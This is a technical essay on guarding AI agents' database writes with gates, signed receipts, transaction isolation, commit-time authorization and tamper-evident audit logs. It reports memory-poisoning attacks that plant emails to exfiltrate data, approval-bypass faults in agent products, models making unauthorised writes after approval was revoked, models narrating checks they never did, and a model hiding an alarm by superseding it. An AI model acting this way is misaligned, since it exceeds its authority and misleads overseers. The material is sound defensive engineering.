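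For tool results, a separate process sits between the agent and its tools. It holds the signing key and records each call with its arguments, a fingerprint of the output, and whether the call ran and succeeded. The agent can't sign a receipt for a call that never happened, provided it can't read the key and all its calls go through that process. In Maxwell's own tests, the database accepted all 200 authorised writes and blocked 100 unauthorised ones (50 were narration and 50 had forged keys). Every blocked write had an excluded label or a bad signature, so the tests don't show how often a false statement could enter under one of the five permitted classes.

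The main limitation, which Maxwell acknowledges, is that a faulty or malicious tool server can report success for something it didn't do, producing a validly signed false receipt. For payments, a signed receipt from the document archive proves only that the archive returned a total of 2,500, even if the supplier delivered just thirty-six of the forty boxes.

Several signed records are not necessarily independent evidence either. Maxwell's library tries to detect web pages that copy one another before it counts them as separate sources. In one test, it detected all 45 groups of copied pages. In another, it detected every group when about 15% of the wording had been changed, 40% of the groups when about 30% had been changed, and none when about 45% had been changed. If three emails announced the same new bank account in different words, such a check would probably count them as three sources.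 A company should count the channels through which it confirmed the account, not the messages that mention it.

### Endorsement by a person

Some values, such as Norrland Paper's new account, aren't in any table yet, so only a person can give them more authority. *PerMIT* trusts only what the user has typed or confirmed. For other stored text, the agent receives only a *handle*, a reference it can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the agent tries to use a handle in a sensitive action, the gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user accepts or rejects the value. If the agent types a value itself, the gate lets it through without asking only if it matches, byte for byte, something the user typed or has already endorsed for that tool.

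The developers tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an email in an agent's memory, designed to make the agent send the attacker private data in a later session. With a language model making the decisions at the gate, no attack succeeded on the four main models. Even when the gate accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results are little evidence that the defence works. The results for Kimi K2.5 are stronger evidence, because 80% of attacks on it succeeded with two of the undefended memory systems.

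The models at the gate wrongly rejected between 8% and 32% of legitimate requests, depending on the combination of models. The developers didn't measure how long people would take to review the requests, or how often reviewers would accept a bad one.

An endorsement in *PerMIT* covers one exact value for one tool. It has no time limit and isn't tied to a task, a purpose or the other values in the call. If a clerk endorses the account ending in 4410 for the payment tool, the agent could later use it in a payment to a different supplier. A payments gate should store each endorsement as a row with the supplier, field, value and clerk, and check all four.

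The developers define trust as provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness. The clerk's screen can show that an email named the account, but not who owns the account. Before accepting it, the clerk should ring Norrland Paper on the phone number already in the supplier table, because the email's sender could have included a false phone number too.

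## Making the check and the commit one operation

Suppose a clerk confirms Norrland Paper's new account by telephone and endorses it. An hour later the supplier closes the account, and the clerk withdraws the endorsement. If the gate reads the endorsement before the withdrawal but inserts the payment row afterward, the company pays into a closed account.

A correct verdict can become wrong if the state that the gate read changes before the gate writes. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. To prevent it, the gate has to make the check and the commit a single operation, so that nothing the verdict depends on can change in between.

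### Two payments and one limit

Order 17 is worth 10,000, and its committed payments come to 7,000. Two more invoices arrive for 2,000 each. The gate handles them at the same moment in two transactions, A and B.

1. A adds up the committed payments and gets 7,000.
2. B adds up the committed payments and also gets 7,000.
3. A calculates 7,000 + 2,000 = 9,000, which is within the limit, and inserts its row.
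4. B makes the same calculation and inserts its row.
5. Both commit, and the payments on the order now come to 11,000.

The rule and the arithmetic are correct, but the gate checked B's payment against a state that didn't include A's payment, then added B's payment to one that did. This breaks the third assumption of the authority-separation theorem, that each record satisfies the rules in the current state of the store.

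Putting the check and the insert in one transaction isn't enough, because A and B are each already a single transaction. A transaction's *isolation level* determines what it can read of another's work. The table gives the outcome for these two payments in PostgreSQL.

| Method | What happens | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed, the default level | The gate admits both payments | 11,000 |
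| Repeatable Read | The gate admits both payments | 11,000 |
| Serializable | One transaction fails, and the gate rejects its payment on the retry | 9,000 |
| Read Committed with a lock on the order | B waits for A, and the gate then rejects B's payment | 9,000 |
| Repeatable Read with the same lock | B waits for A, and the gate then admits B's payment | 11,000 |

At Read Committed, each query sees other transactions' changes only if they were committed before the query began, according to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*. A hasn't committed when B adds up the payments, so B's sum leaves out A's row. Repeating the sum just before the insert would make this error less likely but wouldn't prevent it, because A might still not have committed.

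At Repeatable Read, all of a transaction's queries read from one snapshot, which PostgreSQL takes at the first query. Database researchers call this *snapshot isolation*. PostgreSQL stops such a transaction if it tries to change a row that another transaction has changed since the snapshot. A and B only insert rows, so PostgreSQL finds no conflict and lets both commit.

In a similar example from the manual, one transaction adds up the values in class 1 of a table, gets 30, and inserts 30 into class 2. Another adds up class 2, gets 300, and inserts 300 into class 1. If either had finished before the other began, the later sum would have been 330. Both can still commit at Repeatable Read. The manual warns that attempts to enforce business rules at this level are unlikely to work without careful explicit locking.

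### Serializable transactions

At the Serializable level, PostgreSQL also tracks which data each transaction reads and writes. If it finds a pattern that might not match any order of running the transactions one at a time, it rolls one of them back with error code 40001. The calling program must then run the whole transaction again. Suppose PostgreSQL rolls back B. On the retry, B's sum is 9,000, the new total would be 11,000, and the limit rule rejects the payment.

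The advantage is that programmers can write each rule as if nothing else were running. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI*, a transaction that does the right thing alone will do the right thing in any mix of serializable transactions, or fail with an error. Getting this benefit takes some care:

- Every transaction that takes part has to run at this level. In the manual's example, both transactions can commit if just one of them runs at Repeatable Read. The caller chooses the level before `ledger.admit` starts, so the function should read the `transaction_isolation` setting and refuse to run at the wrong one.
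- A verdict from a transaction that later fails is worthless. The service may tell the producer "admitted" only after the commit.
- A query that scans the whole payments table counts as reading all of it, so payments on unrelated orders can cause failures. An index on the order number makes this less likely.
- The protection doesn't extend to replicas, according to PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level*, so the gate has to read balances from the primary server.

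### Locking the order

The other solution is to make B wait. At Read Committed, the gate function can lock the order's row before it adds up the payments:

```sql
SELECT total_value FROM ledger.orders
WHERE order_no = 17
FOR UPDATE;

SELECT (coalesce(sum(amount), 0) + 2000.00 <= 10000.00) IS TRUE
FROM ledger.payments
WHERE order_no = 17;
```

A takes the lock first, and B's first query waits until A commits. B's second query then starts with a fresh view of the data and returns a sum of 9,000. The lock and the sum need separate queries because a combined query would fix its view of the payments before waiting for the lock. Locking the existing payment rows instead wouldn't help, since `FOR UPDATE` locks only the rows that a query returns and A's new payment doesn't exist yet. The lock protects the limit only if every program that inserts payments takes it. Gate closure makes that much easier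 to ensure.

The last row of the table shows that raising the isolation level as an extra precaution can make B use an outdated sum. At Repeatable Read, B's snapshot dates from before it started waiting for the lock, so B still calculates a sum of 7,000 when it gets the lock after A commits. PostgreSQL would raise an error if A had changed the order's row, but A only locked it.

A company that keeps a running total in each order's row can check and update it in one command:

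```sql
UPDATE ledger.orders
SET paid = paid + 2000.00
WHERE order_no = 17 AND paid + 2000.00 <= total_value;
```

At Read Committed, B waits for A here too. PostgreSQL then rechecks the condition on the updated row, finds that 11,000 is too much, and changes nothing. It raises no error, so the function has to count the changed rows and reject the payment if the count is zero.

When payments need locks on both an order and a department's budget, one transaction can lock the order while another locks the budget, leaving each waiting for the other. PostgreSQL breaks this deadlock by stopping one of them with error code 40P01, and its *Serialization Failure Handling* says that retrying the stopped transaction may make sense. Always locking the order before the budget avoids the deadlock.

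For a rule about one order, the row lock is simple and easy to test. Serializable transactions are better when the rules read so many tables that nobody can confidently list the locks required.

### The same invoice twice at the same moment

Duplicates can cause the same race. If two copies of one invoice reach the gate together, neither transaction finds an earlier payment. The UNIQUE constraint on supplier and invoice number then makes the later insert wait and fail with error code 23505. PostgreSQL's documentation suggests retrying such failures in some cases, and a retry is appropriate here. On the retry, the gate finds the committed payment and returns its number. It has to look for that payment before it applies the order limit, because the repeat may otherwise fail that check and the producer may treat the invoice as unpaid.

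The constraint doesn't help with a proposal that the gate deferred or rejected, because no payment row exists. A producer that lost its connection may submit the proposal again because it has no confirmation that the first one arrived. An idempotency key on the proposal solves this. *ZeroGate* stores each approval request this way, under an operation identifier with a hash of its contents. A producer that repeats the request gets the original signed response. If it uses the same identifier for different contents, the service refuses the request.

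For invoices, the proposals table could have a key column whose values are unique within each login. Ordinary code should create the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, because a model asked to submit the invoice again might write a new key. The gate should answer a repeated proposal with its current status, since a proposal that was in quarantine an hour ago may have become a payment.

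### ZeroGate's admission transaction

*ZeroGate* shows how to combine the check, the use of an approval and the record of the decision. An approval service first signs a short-lived pass for one exact action, such as uploading a particular file to a particular location. Each pass contains a *nonce*, an identifier that the gate accepts only once. When the agent is ready to act, the gate opens a SQLite transaction that takes the database's write lock at the start, and then does the following:

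1. It reads the stored policy version, state fingerprint and revocation counter, and makes a fixed copy of the pass.
2. It checks the signature, the issuer, the nonce and any quota.
3. It runs the rules on the database's own values, not the caller's.
4. It prepares a receipt that ties the verdict to the pass and the action. If the verdict is to execute, it records the nonce as used and deducts the quota.
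5. It stores the receipt, commits, and only then returns the verdict.

A unique key on the nonce prevents a second use, and a foreign key prevents the database from storing a used nonce without its receipt. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, the gate admitted one. When eight processes presented different passes against a quota of three, it admitted three. The developer ran each test once, so the results are demonstrations and can't give a failure rate.

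If the commit fails or its outcome is unclear, the gate returns a denial, even though the database may already have recorded the nonce as used. This can block a legitimate action but can't authorise it twice. In another test, the developer killed the process after the commit and before the upload. The receipt survived, but the gate refused the pass when the process presented it again, so the test program had to send the saved request itself. A payments system needs its outbox because it can also crash after committing a record and before sending the request.

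The guarantee covers only one database, so two regional gates with separate databases can both accept a copy of the same pass. The stored policy version may also be out of date. If somebody revokes a permission in another system and nobody updates the gate's copy, the pass will still match the database and the gate will admit the action. *ZeroGate* states a formal guarantee that a fresh review would have allowed any admitted action. That guarantee assumes the evidence is current, but the software has no mechanism for keeping it current.

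Preparing approvals early gives the facts they rely on more time to change. In a test with one worker writing files to cloud storage, early approval cut the 95th-percentile time for the final authorisation step from 25.0 to 11.4 milliseconds. But the mean time from the start of preparation to the verified write rose from 53 milliseconds to almost 4.3 seconds, mostly because prepared actions waited for the rest of their batch.

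### Approvals are part of the state

An approval, like an order's balance, can change while a payment is waiting, but a check on the data alone can't detect a changed approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro, gives an example in which an owner revokes a software deployment's only approval at the last moment. The files and the target stay the same, so a check on their versions passes and the service deploys the software without permission.

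Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires that when a change becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that change. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence. The right-hand column applies them to an invoice for 2,500.

| Evidence | Requirement | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact change | R. Osei approved the payment and has not withdrawn the approval |
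| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The order still has the terms that R. Osei saw |
| Dependency | Earlier steps have finished | The warehouse has finished its count |
| Binding | The request matches the approved one | The supplier, order, amount and account are the same |
| Eligibility | The process making the request may still continue | Nobody has cancelled this payment run |

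Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the designer decides which of the other three apply. CommitGate, the accompanying software, collects signed claims from the services responsible for each fact and looks for one justification that passes every check. If R. Osei withdraws an approval but another manager's complete approval still stands, the payment can go ahead.

All the evidence has to belong to the same justification. Write $\text{holds}(J, s)$ if justification $J$ has valid evidence of kind $s$ at commit. The correct test and a tempting wrong one differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

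$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \text{holds}(J,s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall s\ \exists J:\ \text{holds}(J,s).$$

The formula on the right accepts a grant from one justification and a premise from another. In Santos-Grueiro's example, somebody gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes that approval.

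| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it was for version 8 |

A program that checks each column separately finds a live approval and a current version, so it allows the change. Both claims are genuine, but no live approval covers version 8. CommitGate avoids the error by having each service sign its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to.

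This mistake is easy to make in SQL. Suppose each approval records the version of the order that the approver saw, and the view `live_approvals` leaves out withdrawn approvals.

```sql
-- Wrong: the two conditions can match different approvals
SELECT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM ledger.live_approvals
               WHERE source_doc = 'INV-2231')
   AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM ledger.approvals
               WHERE source_doc = 'INV-2231' AND order_version = 8);

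-- Right: one approval has to meet both conditions
SELECT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM ledger.live_approvals
               WHERE source_doc = 'INV-2231' AND order_version = 8);
```

Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in cases constructed for the tests, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

A version number can also be too strict a premise. If every payment raises the order's version, one payment invalidates all the other approvals on that order. In nine harmless test cases in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the gate admitted all nine writes with claims about only the relevant facts, and none with counters covering a whole service. For order 17, the approval should depend on the supplier and the agreed terms, and the limit rule can handle the balance.

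### Approvals that covered something else

The evidence from real products is 17 security advisories for three AI agent programs, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. Their makers have fixed all the faults. In five cases, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, if an OpenClaw user approved running a script, the program would still run it after someone had rewritten its contents.

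In the other 12 faults, nothing had changed, but the program did something the approval didn't cover. Cursor showed users a command to approve but hid its arguments. Claude Code ran the latest code from a branch that had the same name as the version the user had approved. A lock wouldn't have prevented these faults, because they involved no race. The program has to show the person the whole request, store exactly what the person approved, and compare the request with that record at execution. A payment approval screen that showed the amount but not the bank account would have the same fault.

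Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro's selection rules admitted only failures of this sort. The counts therefore don't show how common such failures are, or whether OpenClaw is worse than its competitors.

### Agents that continued without approval

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also tested whether models notice when their authority changes. Five models carried out 18 tasks that ended in a permanent write. Their instructions allowed the write only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. During the task, the test program withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The model then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorised write when no gate stopped it.

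| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider refused some requests. The "no signal" column overstates how careless the models were, because in 22 of the 36 runs they could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, their ordinary reading tools could have revealed it, but GPT still made an unauthorised write in eight and Sonnet in nine.

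A notice worked well for the stronger models, but it has to arrive before the model sends the write. Twelve of Qwen's 15 unauthorised writes with a notice happened because the model sent the write together with the preparation step, so no notice could reach it first. The status tool helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models used it in at most half of their runs, and their results improved much less.

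When the gate checked authority inside the write, no unauthorised write got through. This result holds by construction, because the gate and the program that scored the runs applied the same rule. It confirms that the code works as designed, but the scoring would miss any error caused by a fact the rule left out. The gate also refused no writes in the runs where nothing had changed, which is unsurprising given the shared rule.

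A more useful comparison varied the position of the check, testing each defence against 12 unauthorised writes on three simulated services. Checking the resource again shortly before the write stopped only three. The nine that got through included all three cases in which authority disappeared after the check. Checking everything inside the write stopped all 12, with or without CommitGate in front. A function like `ledger.admit` can therefore be just as safe without CommitGate if it checks all the required evidence in its own transaction.

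In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and published the results after the owner had silently revoked permission to publish to production. A service that checked only the code's version published all 12 fixes. Each fix passed its tests, so a score based on task completion would have counted all 12 as successes. The gate instead blocked publication to production, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a separately approved staging site, as its instructions allowed.

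CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step, compared with simpler code that made the same checks. It added less than 1 millisecond on average to a complete operation, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Because both versions checked authority, these figures include only the delay from CommitGate's signed claims, not the time the checks themselves take.

### When approvals live in another service

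If the approvals table is in the same database as the payments, a lock is enough. The gate locks the approval's row, checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval, and inserts the payment. The function that records withdrawals has to lock the same row. If the withdrawal gets the lock first, the gate finds the withdrawal and rejects the payment. If the gate gets the lock first, the withdrawal waits and then fails, because a committed payment now depends on the approval.

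A company whose approvals are in a separate service can't lock both systems this way. Reading both again just before the write doesn't solve the problem, because an owner can revoke the approval after the last read. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, every write whose approval was revoked after the last read still went through.

CommitGate instead uses a *reservation*, a signed permission for one exact change, which the approval service issues after checking the approval. The reservation names the approval, the policy version, the change and the version of the record, and includes an expiry time and a nonce. The data service accepts the reservation and records its nonce as used in the same transaction as the write, so nobody can use the reservation twice or for a different payment.

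The approval service can still revoke the original approval after issuing the reservation, and the reservation remains valid until it expires. In one simulated case, the service issued a reservation at time 10 with an expiry at 12, and the owner revoked the approval at 11. The data service would still accept the reservation at 12 but not at 13. If a reservation lasts for $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of a common time, the write can happen at most

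$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issued the reservation. A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable or coordinate the two services' commits.

A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but causes more failed writes. When 16 workers shared one client program, the median delay before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, so almost none met a 100-millisecond limit. In a cloud test with a separate process for each worker, the delay was about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of writes to different records succeeded within the same limit.

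When the 16 workers in the cloud test all wrote to one record, only one write in each group succeeded, whatever the lifetime. The first write changed the record's version, and the other 15 reservations still referred to the old version. Sixteen small payments on order 17 would have the same problem if their reservations referred to the order's version, even if the order had room for them all.

In the tests of separate services, approvals were revoked only before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only with a simulated clock, so revocation during that period still needs to be tested with real services.

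An approval can also be withdrawn after the commit, while the payment's row waits in the outbox, so the sender should check for a withdrawal immediately before it calls the bank. If R. Osei withdraws the approval after that call, the company has to ask Norrland Paper for the money back.

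## Admitting records to an audit log

If R. Osei withdraws an approval on the day of a transfer, the company may later need to use the audit log to show whether the withdrawal or the transfer came first. That log needs different admission rules from the payments table.

Nobody can change or remove an entry in an audit log, so a wrong entry stays there, whereas a company can correct an order's balance by reversing a wrong payment. Stricter rules would not solve this, because some entries describe events that should never have happened. If the gate rejected an entry about a forged approval for that reason, it would destroy the evidence. The gate should therefore check who reported the event and how they knew, more than whether the content is acceptable.

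The model may also be describing its own conduct. The gate can compare a transcribed invoice with the original document, but when the model writes "I checked the total against the order", that statement is the only evidence of the check. The "confession" of the agent at PocketOS was an account of this kind.

### Observed and narrated events

The *host system* is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. An *observed event* is one that the host system, or another trusted component, records as it happens. A *narrated event* is one that the model describes. The log for the 2,500 invoice might contain these four entries:

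| Entry | Kind | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | Observed | Tool host | The model's process read INV-2231 |
| $d_2$ | Narrated | Invoice model | "I checked the total against order 17" |
| $d_3$ | Observed | Gate | The gate admitted a payment of 2,500 |
| $d_4$ | Observed | Sender | The bank answered "accepted" |

The gate should set each entry's kind from the login that submitted it, so that no entry from `invoice_model` can count as observed. For an observed event, the gate checks that the submitting component may report events of that type. For example, the tool host may report reads, but only the sender may report transfers. The fields should describe only what the component received. The sender's entry can therefore record the bank's response, but not that the money reached Norrland Paper.

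The tool host should write one entry before each call and another with the outcome. If it crashes in between, the auditor finds a call without an outcome and knows to investigate.

A narrated entry needs a field for each action the model claims, because a model-free gate can't interpret the sentence in $d_2$. If the model has to submit "read, order 17" along with its text, the gate can search for a matching event. Here it finds none, because the tool host recorded only a read of the invoice. The gate should still admit the entry, marked "no matching event", because a false account is useful evidence about the model. Ordinary reports should leave such entries out.

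*MemLineage* records the writer of each memory as a user, an agent, a tool or an external source. It also stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the original data and another of the prompt given to the model. An auditor who has kept a copy of the prompt can therefore check whether it is the one used for a particular memory.

Observations also need a gate. In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng treat a report of a disruption as a proposal, which changes the system's current state only if the gate admits it.

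### A Merkle tree with four entries

PostgreSQL's privileges stop the model from editing the log, but they don't stop a superuser. A *Merkle tree* lets an outsider detect such edits. It uses a hash function $H$, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs for which $H$ gives the same value.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the rules for building the tree. Each entry gets a hash, and the program then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, the *root*. For the four entries above,

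$$h_i = H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, d_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$

$$R_4 = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The sign $\|$ means joining the data end to end. The bytes 00 and 01 distinguish entries from combined hashes. Without them, a log whose only entry was $h_{12}$ followed by $h_{34}$ would have the same root as this one.

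An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has $d_2$ and the root $R_4$. The log's operator supplies $h_1$ and $h_{34}$, and the auditor does the rest:

1. Compute $h_2$ from $d_2$.
2. Combine $h_1$ and $h_2$ to get $h_{12}$.
3. Combine $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$, and check that the result equals $R_4$.

The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries, which may be confidential. The proof also stays short as the log grows. For a million entries, it needs at most 20 hashes.

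A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains everything in a shorter one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries. The third entry had no partner then, so the root was

$$R_3 = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_3).$$

The operator now supplies $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor combines $h_{12}$ with $h_3$ and checks the result against the saved $R_3$. The auditor then combines $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$, and checks the result against $R_4$. The same $h_{12}$ and $h_3$ produce both roots, so the first three entries are unchanged.

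If an administrator had changed the 2,500 in $d_3$ to 250 after the auditor saved $R_3$, the altered entry would have a different $h_3$, so no set of hashes could connect the new tree to the old root.

All of this works only if somebody outside the company's control has saved a root. Otherwise the administrator can edit the entry, rebuild the tree and publish the new root as if it were the original. An operator can also show different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks don't detect this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The company could send the root and the number of entries to its external auditor and its bank every night. If the auditor and the bank compared what they received, they would notice any difference.

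Both proofs would still verify if $d_2$ were false, because the program computes $h_2$ from the characters of the entry and the proofs use only hashes. A valid inclusion proof for $d_2$ shows that the sentence is in the log, but not that the model checked the total.

### What Certificate Transparency logs accept

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to log website certificates. A certification authority issues a certificate to confirm that a key belongs to a domain. If the authority issues one to the wrong party, that party could impersonate the site. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, but the logs don't prevent authorities from issuing them. Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency is an experimental specification, not an internet standard.

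Anyone may submit a certificate. To be able to trace each one to an authority and to avoid a flood of junk, the log must reject a submission unless it meets these conditions:

- It includes the chain of certificates that links it to an authority on the log's list, in the right order. The log may not reorder the chain or fetch missing intermediate certificates from elsewhere.
- Each intermediate certificate is marked as one whose holder may issue others.
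- The chain is no longer than the certificates higher up allow.
- If it is a precertificate, an authority's signed notice of a certificate it is about to issue, it has the prescribed format.

A certificate can pass these tests and still be faulty, for example because it has expired, the authority has revoked it, or it contains encoding errors. Laurie and colleagues allow a log to accept such certificates but don't require it. They consider accepting them useful because it helps people monitor whether authorities follow the rules. The log must also keep the whole chain, so that an authority can't avoid blame.

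An audit log for payments can take the same approach. If the nightly job finds that order 17 is overpaid, the log gate should check that the report came from the nightly job and names a real order. It shouldn't apply the order limit, because the entry is meant to report that somebody exceeded it.

### Registration policies in SCITT

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) extends the idea to signed statements about any product, such as a list of a program's components or the result of a security scan. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the architecture as a standards-track document in June 2026. The IETF's steering group was still balloting on a companion draft for the programming interface, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, on 18 May 2026, when one member asked for further discussion.

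*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a *transparency service* that checks each statement, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. The service must verify the signature and trace the signer's identity to an authority it trusts. Operators may add further checks, including checks on the content, in a *registration policy*, but need not. The service can register encrypted statements that it cannot read.

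The architecture requires the operator to register each policy and the list of trusted authorities in the same log as the statements. The service must apply the policy most recently committed to the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks. For a payments log, the company would have to append each new version of the admission rules as an entry before the gate could use it. The auditor could then find the rules behind any verdict without relying on the company's separate code archive.

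The first policy has no earlier policy to be checked against. A service may accept it without checks, start with a built-in policy, or let an administrator install it through a separate authenticated channel. Birkholz and colleagues prefer methods that use only registration, because auditors can then follow every change from the log.

Registration proves only that a particular issuer made a statement, which may be false. The order of entries may also differ from the order in which the statements were signed, because issuers may submit them late. Certificate Transparency doesn't require strict chronological order either. To establish whether R. Osei's withdrawal came before the transfer, the auditor therefore needs the times that the approvals application and the sender recorded, and has to allow for any difference between their clocks.

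One provision weakens the promise that nobody removes entries by letting the operator roll the log back if an attacker steals a service's signing key. The operator returns the log to a point before the theft and issues new receipts. Anyone who saved a root that covers the discarded entries will find that the new log fails the consistency check, just as it would after tampering. A company that allows rollbacks should announce each one outside the log and keep the discarded entries.

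### Corrections

A component can make a mistake, such as recording the bank's answer under the wrong payment number. To correct it, the component appends a new entry that *supersedes* the old one and includes the old entry's number and a reason for the change. Both entries remain in the log. An everyday view can leave out superseded entries, while auditors read the full history.

In SCITT, an issuer can supersede its own statement by registering another on the same subject. Other issuers may publish contradictory statements, and each reader decides whom to believe. An audit log inside one company can have stricter rules. The model may supersede its own accounts but never an observed event. A component may correct only its own entries, and a person who corrects an entry must give a name and a reason. A UNIQUE constraint on the "supersedes" column stops two corrections from replacing the same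 entry, so a second correction has to refer to the first.

Auditors should look closely when a model supersedes its own account, because the change may reveal more than either version. For example, a model might first write "I checked the total" and then, after a complaint, change this to "I did not have access to the order". The everyday view would show only the second statement.

The view of which records are current is easy to get wrong. Chang and Geng tested seven cases of cancelled and superseded records. Systems they deliberately built without the necessary rules admitted five invalid cancellations and made seven errors in the current state, such as showing ineffective records as current. *Mnemosyne* made no such errors and admitted both valid cancellations. The test confirms that *Mnemosyne*'s rules work on these cases, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary software fails.

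### Recording rejections

Rejected proposals belong in the log too, because ten attempts to pay into an unknown account may be the first sign of an attack. But if the log stores a rejected claim, such as "Norrland Paper's account ends in 4410", in the same form as admitted facts, a careless query may later return it as a fact, or another model may use it as one.

The entry should therefore record the gate's decision, for example "gate rejected proposal 612 under the account rule". The proposal's text can go in a separate table with restricted access, with only its hash in the log. SCITT allows the same arrangement for large or sensitive statements. If the company has to delete personal data, it can delete the text without changing the tree. It should add a random value to short texts before hashing them, because otherwise somebody could guess the text by hashing likely candidates. The company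 should store that value with the text and delete both at the same time.

If `ledger.admit` rejects a payment by raising an error, PostgreSQL rolls back the whole transaction, including the log entry about the rejection. To keep the entry, the function should insert it, return "reject" as an ordinary result and let the transaction commit. Chang and Geng's tests would catch the missing entry because they read verdicts and reasons from the stored record instead of relying on the program's return value.

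*Mnemosyne* keeps rejected proposals searchable so that other components can use them to rank future proposals. If a model reads a rejected proposal, the proposal should be labelled as rejected, and the least-trusted-source rule should apply to anything the model writes afterwards.

The log also has to show whether the model or the gate refused a request, because the model might answer differently next time. In a pilot test of *Mnemosyne* with proposals from several language models, Claude refused a request for a global rollback because the rollback would have violated committed evidence. The researchers recorded this as a refusal by the model and did not count it among the gate's safety rejections.

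### Finding missing entries

No gate can force a component to submit a record, so a company has to check for missing ones. Each component should number its own entries before sending them. If the log contains numbers 41, 42 and 44 from the tool host, 43 is missing. The model must not assign these numbers, because it could leave out an event and number the rest without a gap.

An ordinary PostgreSQL identity column is unsuitable here because it skips a number whenever a transaction rolls back. The tool host can instead keep a counter in its own database and increment it in the same transaction that stores the unsent entry. It then resends the entry until the log confirms it. A UNIQUE constraint on the component and its number prevents resending from creating duplicate entries.

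Numbering can't reveal missing entries at the end of the series, because if the tool host sends nothing after 42, there is no gap. The host should therefore send a short entry every few minutes with the highest number it has used, even when nothing else has happened. If these entries stop, somebody should find out why.

An entry can also disappear after the log has accepted it. A Certificate Transparency log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, which is a commitment to add the certificate within a fixed period. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't produce one, the timestamp is evidence that the commitment wasn't met. A payments log can return similar receipts to the components that submit records.

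Neither numbers nor receipts help when the component never saw the event. At PocketOS, the agent called the hosting provider directly, and a tool host that recorded only approved database calls would have had nothing to number. To find such events, the company has to compare the log with a source that the model and the tool host don't control. For payments, this is the bank statement:

```sql
SELECT b.payment_no AS at_bank, l.payment_no AS in_log,
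       b.amount AS bank_amount, l.amount AS log_amount
FROM recon.bank_statement b
FULL JOIN recon.logged_transfers l ON l.payment_no = b.payment_no
WHERE b.amount IS DISTINCT FROM l.amount;
```

The query finds transfers that appear in only one of the two tables or whose amounts differ between them. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as a transfer the bank hasn't processed yet. The bank statement has to come directly from the bank, because a copy the sender writes would repeat the sender's omissions.

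Both public systems also rely on users of the records to refuse any that weren't logged. Under Certificate Transparency, browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, so authorities will have to submit them. Birkholz and colleagues concede that issuers may register only some of their statements, and advise readers to accept only those with a receipt from a service the readers trust. Similarly, the sender could refuse to call the bank until it has a receipt for the payment's log entry.

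### Repairs that remove the alarm

If the gap at number 43 triggers an alarm and the company asks a model to fix the problem, the model could propose an entry that supersedes the alarm and labels it a false positive. The original alarm would stay in the log but disappear from the everyday view, so a monitoring program that reads this view would report no problems.

The rule that stops a model from clearing an overpayment flag by deleting it applies here too. Chang and Geng call it *evidence-preserving repair*. Let $F$ be the fault, $E$ the evidence that triggered the repair, and $r$ the proposed repair. The gate may admit $r$ only if

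$$\text{resolved}_C(F) \ \lor\ \text{in force and readable}(E),$$

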